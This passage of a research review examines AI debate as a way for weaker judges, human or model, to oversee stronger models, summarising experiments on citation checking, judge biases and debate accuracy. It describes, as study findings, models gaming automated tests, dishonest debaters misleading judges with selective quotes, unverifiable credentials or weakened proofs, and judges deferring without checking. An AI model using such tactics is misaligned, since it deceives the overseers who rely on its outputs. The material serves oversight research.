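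Research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports, have a similar problem. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 130 research questions and used another model to compare each cited claim with the page behind the link. For models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to relevant pages. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. More searching made this worse. Raising the limit on tool calls from two to 150 cut the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

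These figures may be too harsh, because where several sentences shared one link, the software tested all of them against that page, including some that the model may not have meant the link to cover. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* distinguishes claims with the wrong citation from claims that no retrieved page supports. The citation attached to a claim supported it 30% to 46% of the time. Many of the other claims were supported by another page that the chatbot had cited or retrieved, but at least 15% to 20% of all claims had no support in any page it had retrieved.

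Models seem to make more errors when the text is longer or there are more documents. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source research systems in which several models pass text to one another. Steps that summarized or extracted text from a single document made errors in 1% to 15% of the sentences tested. In one system, a step that summarized all the results of a search made errors in 62%. A debater that quotes one page in a short argument is doing the kind of work that had the lower error rates.

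Software cannot determine by matching words whether a passage supports a claim, and language models are unreliable at judging this too. Verma showed models a passage of legal writing with the text it cited, and asked whether the citation supported the passage. The models caught 93% to 100% of the errors when Verma had substituted an unrelated case, but when only the page number was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in lawyers' briefs.

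In one of these tests, the passage quoted a rule that courts must analyze statements in context, but the cited page was about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page explicitly stated the rule. In 92% of the errors GPT-5 missed in passages containing a quotation, the quoted words were not on the page. A text search would have caught those errors, so a judge should use software to check quotations word for word. A stricter prompt made the models catch more wrong pages but also reject more correct citations. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on court opinions, detection rose from 59% to 78% and false alarms from 12% to 36%.

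*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) likewise describes automated checkers as inconsistent and in disagreement with one another. An opponent could help the judge by pointing out that the cited page is about casinos, which is much easier to confirm than the absence of legal support. But these studies tested models without opponents, so they do not show how often an opponent would notice such a mismatch.

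### Quotations selected to mislead

A debater can also accurately quote a real study and repeat its conclusion without mentioning that several other teams failed to replicate it. Menick and colleagues gave this as an example of a failure that GopherCite could not prevent. A judge can't detect this problem from the study or the quotation, so someone has to find and cite the failed replications. The researchers suggested giving that job to an opponent, as in debate.

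An opponent also lets a debater defend claims that no quotation could support. To show that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a debater would otherwise have to list every president's occupations. In a debate, the claim can stand unless the opponent names a president who was one. This doesn't work for a claim such as "less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word 'foam'", because no single article refutes it. Menick and colleagues thought such claims would need a stronger protocol. The judge could look at a random sample of articles, as long as neither debater had picked it.

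This relies on the opponent knowing what is missing, and Litvak's test of AI reviewers suggests that models find omissions harder to detect than false statements. Even if the opponent replies with its own quotation, the judge has two genuine but conflicting quotations and must decide which source to trust. GopherCite did not address this problem because it accepted whatever Google returned. A list of approved sources would not be enough, because good sources contain errors and no list covers every subject. Medical guidelines, for example, go out of date, as Zhang and colleagues noted about their own test. Debaters would therefore have to argue about whether their sources are reliable as well as what the sources contain.

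### Evidence that needs no trust in a source

A judge can check some evidence without trusting whoever wrote it. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) suggested that debaters could give the judge code to run. One wrongly sorted list is enough to refute the claim that a program sorts every list correctly.

Running code is less useful for showing that a claim is true, because a program that sorts a thousand lists correctly may fail on the next one. A model can also learn to pass a test without doing the task. Naboulsi describes a 2026 audit in which researchers found that 16% of 1,968 tasks checked automatically by software could be exploited. If the code analyzes data, running it confirms the calculation but not the data, so the judge still has to trust the data's source.

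A Lean proof can cover every possible input to a sorting program, but the judge still has to understand the theorem. If the theorem is only that the output is always in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The theorem must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A dishonest proposer could leave out that requirement and present the weaker theorem as proof that the program works.

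In this example, the critic can expose the gap by running the program once. But when the theorem relies on pages of definitions, the gap may be as hard to explain as an error in an ordinary argument.

### When a few checks make the judge worse

A small experiment in 2026 found that being able to verify claims does not always help a judge. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, could read the descriptions and debated each question three times, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The judge could not read the descriptions, but it could ask another copy of the model whether the text supported an assertion, and this checker could answer yes, no or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

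| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

The experimenter then read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks and incorrectly with them. For the larger judge, about 60% of these reversals began when the checker rejected a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it. The checker should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no", and the judge held this against the honest side.

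About 80% of the smaller judge's reversals had a different cause. The judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. The checker correctly confirmed it, and the judge then concluded that the dishonest debater had the better argument.

The larger judge was right 98% of the time without any checks, so the experiment left little room for improvement. Some of the smaller judge's changes could be due to chance, and a better checker would remove many of the larger judge's errors. The reversals caused by irrelevant facts are more troubling for debate, because debate works only if the judge checks the claim that settles the dispute. In this experiment, each debater made three speeches and the judge chose what to check. A few checks may therefore help only if the rules of the debate direct them to the claim that decides the answer, or if the judge can recognize that claim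 without help.

### Finding evidence or checking arguments

When debate succeeds in hidden-text tests, the exchange may be helping the judge tell good reasoning from bad, or the debaters may simply be finding the sentences that answer the question. Bowman, whose group created the reading-comprehension questions behind many of these tests, noted that the debaters quote from the story at every turn. If a debate runs long enough, they quote the entire story, and the judge can read it and ignore the debate.

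Khan and colleagues' results point toward the second explanation, since judges did best when the debaters could only quote. Debaters help the judge by finding the right passages in a long document, and an opponent adds passages that the other side would rather leave out. But a judge who has both sides' passages and can understand them no longer needs to rely on the debaters' reasoning.

Bowman's group wrote a harder test made up of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Skilled people from other fields get most of them wrong, even after searching the web for half an hour or more. On such questions, a quotation may establish a property of a chemical without showing which compound a reaction produces.

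Experimenters could separate the two explanations by giving one group of judges the full debate and another only the quotations from it. A third group could get an equal number of passages chosen by a neutral search tool. If all three groups did equally well, a good search would have been enough. If judges did better with the debate's quotations than with the search tool's passages, competition would have improved the choice of evidence. The arguments would have helped only if judges who read the full debate did better than those who saw only its quotations.

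## When does a debate help a judge that is a weaker model?

Most evidence about judges that can read everything but can't work out the answer comes from language-model judges, because training needs far more verdicts than people can give. The human judges in OpenAI's trials ended up spending about an hour on each debate. At that pace, 100,000 verdicts would take one person about 50 years of full-time work. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a debate between two open models about a programming problem cost about six cents, including the verdict. At that price, 100,000 would cost about $6,000. When Claude Opus 4.6 debated logic puzzles, each debate cost about $1.55.

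Experimenters usually make the judge weaker than the debaters to imitate people supervising systems more capable than themselves. But a weaker model is an imperfect substitute for a human judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that debate made human judges more accurate but had mixed effects on model judges.

### Mixed results in 2024

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran the first test of debate across many kinds of task. In three of their nine tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The ninth task used questions with images. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and four models of varying strength judged.

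With assigned sides, debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every type of task. A judge that answers the question alone is a harder baseline, and a debate that doesn't beat it adds nothing. When the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, debate beat answering alone for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. But all four judges did best when they read the text themselves.

When nothing was hidden from the judge, the effect of debate depended on which model was judging. Gemma 7B did worse after a debate than alone, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant change. Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, did worse. Kenton and colleagues considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was too weak to follow the debates and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters.

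Debate looked better in another comparison, where one debater defended the answer it would have given anyway and the other had to argue against that answer. Judges noticed wrong answers much more often than they did in consultancy, but they also rejected more right ones.

Kenton and colleagues suggested that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models because developers mostly train them to answer questions, and that a little extra training might help. They also found that asking judges to reason step by step before deciding either lowered their accuracy or made no difference. They suspected that weak judges were relying on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning. These models are more than two years old, and newer judges that do their own checking seem to benefit from it.

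### Five pairs of models

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge from the same developer. Three pairs worked on 976 competitive programming problems, and two worked on the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which ask the solver to infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. The proposer wrote a solution, and the critic could agree or disagree with it. The judge saw the problem, the solution and two rounds of speeches, then decided whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the same proposer defended the same kind of solution without a critic.

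Under these rules, unlike in a zero-sum debate, a critic that agrees with a correct solution wins along with the proposer, so it has no incentive to invent an objection. The results may therefore not hold for critics that win only by defeating the proposer.

The researchers wanted tasks that a computer could score reliably, because poor scoring had spoiled an earlier experiment. On BigCodeBench, a popular set of programming tasks, judges had appeared to accept 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. But many of the programs marked wrong were reasonable. One task described a date range that included both its first and last day, which makes ten days from January 1 to January 10, but the automatic test counted only nine as correct. Elasky and colleagues later found problems of this kind in 57% of the 1,140 tasks.

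They scored judges by macro-F1, because a judge that accepts everything looks accurate when most answers are right. For each of the two labels, "correct" and "incorrect", the F1 score is

2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of answers that the judge rightly gave the label, FP the number it wrongly gave the label, and FN the number that deserved the label but did not get it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores.

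Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts all 100 is 80% accurate, but its F1 is 0.89 for right answers and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.44. A judge that accepts 72 of the right answers and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones is only slightly more accurate, at 84%, but its macro-F1 is 0.75.

The table shows how often each model could solve the problems alone and how much macro-F1 rose from consultancy to debate, in points of 0.01.

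| Debater | Judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
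| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Simpler instructions for the judge reduced the first pair's gain to 7.3 points, so three of the pairs gained about 7 to 16 points from debate. The other two showed no detectable gain, though the experiment could have missed a gain of 3 to 5 points. Extra computation does not seem to explain the benefit, because on the two Qwen pairs, adding a second independent consultant instead of a critic made no significant difference for the larger judge and made the smaller one worse.

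Judges' verdicts in debate differed from those in consultancy mainly in that they accepted fewer wrong solutions. The share of all verdicts that endorsed a wrong solution fell from 16.0% to 8.7% for Qwen3.5-35B, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Wrongful rejections changed by less than three percentage points. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is useful for training, where accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for bad work.

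Hearing only the proposer had the opposite effect on the puzzles. Compared with seeing the bare answer, hearing the proposer's explanation cut the share of verdicts in which the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, rejected a correct rule from 21.0% to 2.5%, but raised the share in which it endorsed an incorrect one from 16.0% to 27.7%.

### The critic has to be the better classifier

Elasky and colleagues explain the difference between the pairs by two conditions that must both hold. One is that the critic must distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones better than the judge can from the solution alone.

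One programming problem shows how a better critic can help. The program had to build a tree of nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a requested total, where a node's subtree is the node and everything below it. For three nodes, the smallest possible total is five, from one node with the other two directly below it. The proposer's program rejected only totals below three, so it wrongly reported success for totals of three and four. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and one trivial case, then accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge rederived it, constructed a new test case and found that the program failed.

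In the three pairs where the judge gained from debate, its macro-F1 afterwards was within three points of the critic's own. In the other two, the critic had almost nothing to add because the judge alone did about as well, scoring slightly higher than the critic in the gpt-oss pair and only 0.7 points lower in the smaller Qwen pair. Both of these judges could nevertheless solve fewer problems than their debaters.

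For debate to help, the debater must have an advantage over the judge. In every debater-judge pair, the debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them: it solved 60% to 74% of problems and checked solutions with 76% to 91% accuracy. This gap was as large in the two pairs where debate failed, so it does not predict when debate will help, although researchers often cite it as the reason that AI feedback can work.

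A stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, then judged the first pair's transcripts. Its macro-F1 after consultancy was 0.81, compared with 0.69 for the original judge. After debates, both judges scored about 0.83 or 0.84, so debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler instructions as well, the advantage fell to 1.9 points and was no longer significant. Debate helped most where the judge was weakest relative to the critic, which is the situation overseers expect to face.

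The same figures suggest that the judge may add little. If a judge only ever does about as well as the critic, a developer could get nearly the same labels without a judge by recording whether the critic agrees. A judge becomes necessary when the critic might mislead, to catch false objections and false endorsements. The critics in this experiment had no incentive to mislead, so it shows that judges can use an honest critic's knowledge, but not that they can resist a dishonest critic.

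### The judge has to check

The other condition is that the judge tests the critic's claims. A judge can instead summarize each side and choose one without checking what the critic said.

One debate with the gpt-oss pair clearly failed. A program had to calculate how many points to block on a grid, given a number n, and it was correct for every n except zero, where it printed four instead of one. The critic identified this case in its last speech, although it misstated what the program would print. The judge then wrote out a table of tests in which the program printed one because of a special rule for zero, but the program had no such rule. The judge rejected the critic's objection with 99% confidence, although it could have found the error by following three lines of code.

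Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of transcripts and record whether the judge had done its own check, either a derivation or a test. The table shows how often the judge had done one when its verdict was correct.

| Judge | Consultancy | Debate | Solution and first critique only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
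| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | 25% |

The last two judges checked less when there was a critic. gpt-oss-20B often did its own work when it saw only the proposer's argument, but it tended to defer to the debaters when it saw both opinions. No person verified Claude's labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a fall from 82% to 16% is too large to be sampling error.

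Whether a debate helps also depends on what the judge checks. In at least 89% of the reviewed cases where a judge accepted a wrong answer to a puzzle, it had adopted the proposer's rule and tested the answer against that rule instead of testing the rule against the puzzle. In one consultancy, Claude Opus 4.5, as the judge, accepted a grid with 165 wrong cells because the cells it checked matched the consultant's claim that the output contained two unaltered copies of the input. After a debate on the same puzzle, it checked all five worked examples and found only one copy in each. The critic had raised this objection and then dropped it, but the judge still followed it up.

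A judge can also make mistakes when it checks the debaters' claims. In one debate about a correct program, the proposer and critic both described accurately how it worked, but Qwen3.5-35B overruled them because it thought it had found a bug, which the preceding line of code prevented. Its instructions had told it to distrust the proposer's defense and build its own tests. Without those instructions, its macro-F1 rose by 8 points after consultancy but barely changed after debates. Removing them made gpt-oss-20B worse, partly because it began giving verdicts in an unreadable format. The same instructions may therefore not suit every judge.

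Checking may not be a separate requirement. In both pairs where debate failed, the judge checked less, but the critic also had no advantage. That alone could explain the failures, since even a diligent judge gains nothing from a critic that knows no more than it does. Testing whether checking matters separately would require a pair with a much better critic and a judge that does not check. There were also only five pairs, and the three that gained from debate were the most capable, so some other property of stronger models could explain the pattern. Elasky and colleagues present the conditions as a hypothesis that fits their data. If it holds, developers could test for both conditions before relying on debate, as a later section discusses.

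### One critique or a whole debate

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When judges in the three successful pairs saw only the solution and this opening critique, they reached the same verdict as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, and their macro-F1 did not differ significantly. Agreement was also 94% for the gpt-oss pair. Rebuttals changed more of Qwen3-4B's verdicts, turning 104 rejections into endorsements and 28 endorsements into rejections, but did not make it more accurate overall.

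A single critique is also cheaper. On the puzzles, it cost about 13 cents instead of 49 with the Gemini models and 76 cents instead of $1.55 with the Claude models. Kenton and colleagues had similarly found no significant effect when they cut debates from three turns to one.

This seems to conflict with the theory, in which later rounds narrow a dispute to something the judge can check. But later rounds have little to narrow when a debater can point to an input that makes a program fail or a worked example that contradicts a proposed rule, because these are already leaf claims. An argument about whether a medical study supports its conclusion might need several rounds to reach a claim that small, and the experiment included no such arguments. Rebuttals might also matter in training, for example by exposing models to a wider range of arguments, but Elasky and colleagues did not test this.

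### How well models judge arguments

In the programming and puzzle experiments, judges could test an objection by working through an example. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) examined how models judge arguments and answers more generally, comparing 21 model judges on three benchmarks. In one of these, JudgeBench, the judge picks the objectively correct answer from a pair, in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were right 96% of the time, GPT-5.4 81% and Llama 3.3 70B 66%, while guessing would give about 50%. The researchers had switched off extended reasoning in several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so their usual performance may differ.

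Another benchmark, MT-Bench, asks judges to predict which of two chatbot answers human experts preferred. All 21 judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time, even though they differed widely in their ability to recognize a correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranked fifth on MT-Bench but near the bottom on JudgeBench. The raw percentages also overstate the judges' ability because some agreement happens by chance. Corrected for chance, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 85% becomes 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer who chose a debate judge for its agreement with human preferences could easily pick one that is poor at recognizing correct answers.

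*Debatable Intelligence* (2025) asks models to rate debate speeches roughly as long as an opinion article. This tests whether a model can assess the quality of a sustained argument. A debate judge has to distinguish that quality from the truth of the conclusion, because an excellent speech can defend a false one.

Models may give too much weight to a speaker's credentials. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) had models judge whether a reply to someone's post was persuasive. When replies combined logic, emotion and appeals to credibility, models rated 66% of them persuasive on average, compared with 57% for people. Models were consistently easier to persuade than people when a reply appealed to credibility. A dishonest debater could exploit this by claiming expertise the judge cannot verify.

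Some judges hardly respond to the debate. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected questions on which people disagree, such as moral dilemmas and matters of taste, and gave five models the option to stay neutral. The models were often neutral when answering directly, but usually took a side when judging or debating. As judges, they tended to keep their initial position, whichever models were arguing.

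Keeping an initial opinion is not a mistake when a question has no right answer, and these models date from 2024 or earlier. But if a judge's prior opinion decides most debates, as may have happened in Carro and colleagues' experiment, debaters rewarded by that judge learn to guess its opinion instead of arguing well.

### Position, length and the judge's own style

Many judges favor an argument because of its position, either first or second. Norman and colleagues measured this bias on MT-Bench by showing each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the answer shown first half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 deviated from this by 0.4 percentage points, GPT-5.4 by 8.3 and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Qwen 3 8B also gave almost identical verdicts when the researchers repeated a test, so consistency is weak evidence that a judge is fair.

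The order of the answers affects some judges more when questions are hard. Reversing it changed 8% of Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts on MT-Bench and 25% on JudgeBench, the harder test, though it affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro less on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found more position bias in debates than in the other formats they tested. Randomizing the order keeps this bias from favoring the truth or a falsehood on average, but the bias still adds noise to individual rewards. Randomizing is harder in a proposer-critic debate because the critic has to respond to an existing answer.

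Randomizing the order stops debaters from choosing a favorable position, but they could still learn in training to exploit a judge that prefers long arguments. Norman and colleagues found almost no such preference, with correlations between length and verdict below 0.011 for all 21 models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found a clearer effect by recording which response was longer in each comparison. Most of its judges preferred longer responses, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. The two studies used different measures and instructions, so it is too early to treat length bias as solved. Most debate experiments impose word limits, which make it harder for debaters to exploit this bias.

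Judges also tend to overrate their own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether programs would pass particular tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to say it had passed if GPT-5, rather than an unrelated model, had written it. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a few models showed no such bias.

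A judge may prefer its own incorrect program because it still misunderstands the problem, rather than out of favoritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers an equally wrong answer from a similarly capable model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that self-preference disappeared on a task with no correct answers when judges did not know who had written each response. Judges scored a response higher when it was labeled as their own and lower when it was labeled as another's, regardless of who had written it.

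Hiding the debaters' identities would remove the effect of labels, but not of shared mistakes. When both debaters are copies of one model, a preference for that model's style should favor neither. But a judge from the same family, like a critic that is a copy of the proposer, may miss the same mistakes the proposer does. In each of Elasky and colleagues' five pairs, both models came from the same family, so their experiment can't show whether an unrelated judge would have caught more.

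A panel of judges from different developers is one possible remedy. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five models from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it, and that including accurate judges mattered more than mixing families. A panel can also agree and be wrong. In *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), leading models often agreed strongly when evaluating debates, partly because some belonged to the same family. Accuracy estimates based on their consensus did not reliably match the official scores.

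## Can people judge debates between language models?

Models on a panel can share the same blind spots, which is one reason to want human judges. Even if models give most of the verdicts, developers will need people's verdicts to train or check those models. The first experiments found that people gained nothing from reading arguments on both sides of a question. Later experiments found gains, but they also changed the task, the debaters and the comparison.

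### What arguments add to quotations

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for answers to questions about science-fiction stories. One writer defended the right answer and another defended a tempting wrong one. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and included one to three short passages from the story. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question and could search the story.

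Workers who had only the story were right 62% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Adding the writers' passages raised this to between 72% and 74%. Adding the arguments as well did not help, and accuracy was 68% to 72%. Nearly a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so nobody rebutted the false ones. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counterarguments. Its 16 judges had done well in a pilot, had up to five minutes per judgment, and could abstain. They were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% with both rounds, a difference that was not statistically significant.

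Michael, Mahdi and colleagues got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), using questions from the same collection. This time the judge could not read the story. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns debating and judging. Debaters wrote up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies with assigned sides.

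Skilled debaters and a judge who can ask questions may explain part of the improvement, but the two studies also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help a reader who already has the relevant passages, whereas Michael and colleagues asked whether two advocates are better than one who defends a falsehood half the time. None of the judges in the second study saw the quotations without the arguments. Consultants quoted slightly more per round than debaters did, so the number of quotations does not explain that study's result. Having an opponent may still have led debaters to choose better quotations.

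Their judges were also overconfident. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who was 80% sure of an answer after two extra rounds therefore scored −0.42 if it was right and −2.42 if it was wrong, while a judge who said 50% at the outset scored −1. The average score was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies, so judges of consultancies would have scored better on average by answering 50% without reading anything. Even in debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

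Debate lost its advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 argued instead of people. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated itself, and 35% of what it quoted in debates had already appeared earlier in the debate, compared with 3% for human debaters. It was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. Human consultants defending the wrong answer misled judges 40% of the time. However, the human judges in Khan and colleagues' 2024 test did benefit from debates between language models.

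### Judges who already have an opinion

People have no prior opinions about the plot of an obscure story, but they do about many of the questions that overseers might want debated. Michael and colleagues noted that they had not tested questions of this kind.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* describes an experiment on claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. The judges were 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with skeptical ones. They questioned either two copies of GPT-4o that were debating or a single copy with an assigned side. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after the questioning.

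| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Skeptics and people with mainstream views both gained about seven points from debate. Debate's lead over consultancy was much larger for people with mainstream views (15.2 points, against 4.7 for skeptics), but only because consultancy made the mainstream group's judgments worse. The lead among skeptics was not statistically significant.

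Holding mainstream views gave people almost no initial advantage in judging the claims, because the claims were so specific. For example, someone who trusts masks might reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks do.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) covers subjects on which people's opinions are weaker. It reports on 507 people and ten scientific or technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and controlled nuclear fusion. Each participant first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers used this answer to sort participants into a "grounded" group and an "erroneous" group of roughly equal size.

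Participants then chose between two specific statements, one consistent with each general view. In the aircraft example, the choice was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had funded exploratory research and then given up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the statements in three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn, and the participant chose again. Comparing each person's two answers keeps prior knowledge from being mistaken for an effect of the debate. Each person judged only one debate, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

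Ninety-two people answered the same question before and after a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 people) to 57.6% (53 people). Nineteen switched to the true statement and four switched away from it. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, 16 switched to the true statement and 18 switched away from it, so accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

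People in the erroneous group gained the most from debate, rising from 20.0% to 44.4%, while the grounded group rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. The erroneous group had more room to improve, and neither change was significant on its own. In another condition, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same development. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

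In both experiments, the opponent's clearest benefit was to protect people who were already right. In one, a lone consultant corrected people who began wrong at least as often as a debate did (41% compared with 35%), but it also misled 44% of those who began right, compared with 11% in debates. Among very confident judges in the COVID-19 experiment, consultancy corrected 42% of those who began wrong and debate corrected 33%, a difference that could be chance. But consultancy misled 27% of those who began right, compared with 13% for debate.

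These results are far from what an overseer would need. Judges of debates picked the correct statement out of two 57.6% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing, and chance could also explain why this is higher than the 48.75% for consultancy. The judges had agreed not to look anything up, so they had to rely on what the debaters told them. In the aircraft debate, one side said that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976 and the other denied that such aircraft functionally existed. A single photograph from a trustworthy source would have settled this.

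### People and models judging the same debates

The researchers also had language models judge these debates. This table shows how often each judge chose the true statement, for models that had not been told what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% |
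| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| People | 41.30% | 57.61% |

Only the gains for GPT-5.2 and for people, and the loss for the small Gemma model, were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's loss narrowly missed significance (p = 0.068). Claude's accuracy also fell significantly after consultancy, from 84.38% to 76.56%, so it seems to have been easy to talk out of right answers whether or not it heard an opponent.

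The study's title refers to improvement from the debates rather than final accuracy. All five larger models were more accurate than people after the debates, probably because they had learned most of the facts in training, which also left them little room to improve. A model would not have this advantage on questions it could not answer from its own knowledge or training data, and these debates do not show how well it would judge them.

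To imitate the human groups, the researchers told models to hold either the true or the false general belief. Among judges told to hold the false one, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. The researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if they met strong reasons, so these numbers may reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions more than how it weighed arguments. In the COVID-19 experiment, GPT-4o judged debates between copies of itself. Giving the judge the backgrounds and beliefs of the human participants raised its accuracy from 69.8% to 78.5%.

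### Adding more judges

The October 2026 study also tested whether judges do better together. In its hybrid condition, 105 people read a debate, gave a verdict, and then joined a chat with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, not knowing that these were language models. The researchers gave each model a demographic persona and told one to defend the true statement and the other the false one. Participants were right 50.5% of the time at the start, 54.3% after the debate and 57.1% after the chat. After the chat, nine people switched to the right answer and six to the wrong one. None of these changes was significant.

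This was closer to a second debate than to a jury, because the models could not give their own answers, even when those answers were correct. People might do better alongside models that can give their own opinions.

Discussing the debate with other people did not help either. Groups of two to four talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Voting without discussion looked better. The majority verdict of three people who had read the same debate was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate. Giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy to 65.3%.

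Weighting votes by confidence works only if confident judges are right more often. In the debates, people who reported a confidence of 75 or more were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for judges overall. After consultancy, however, people were more confident than before but no more accurate. A debater that makes its judges feel sure would therefore gain extra influence over a weighted vote.

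### Swaying a judge with style

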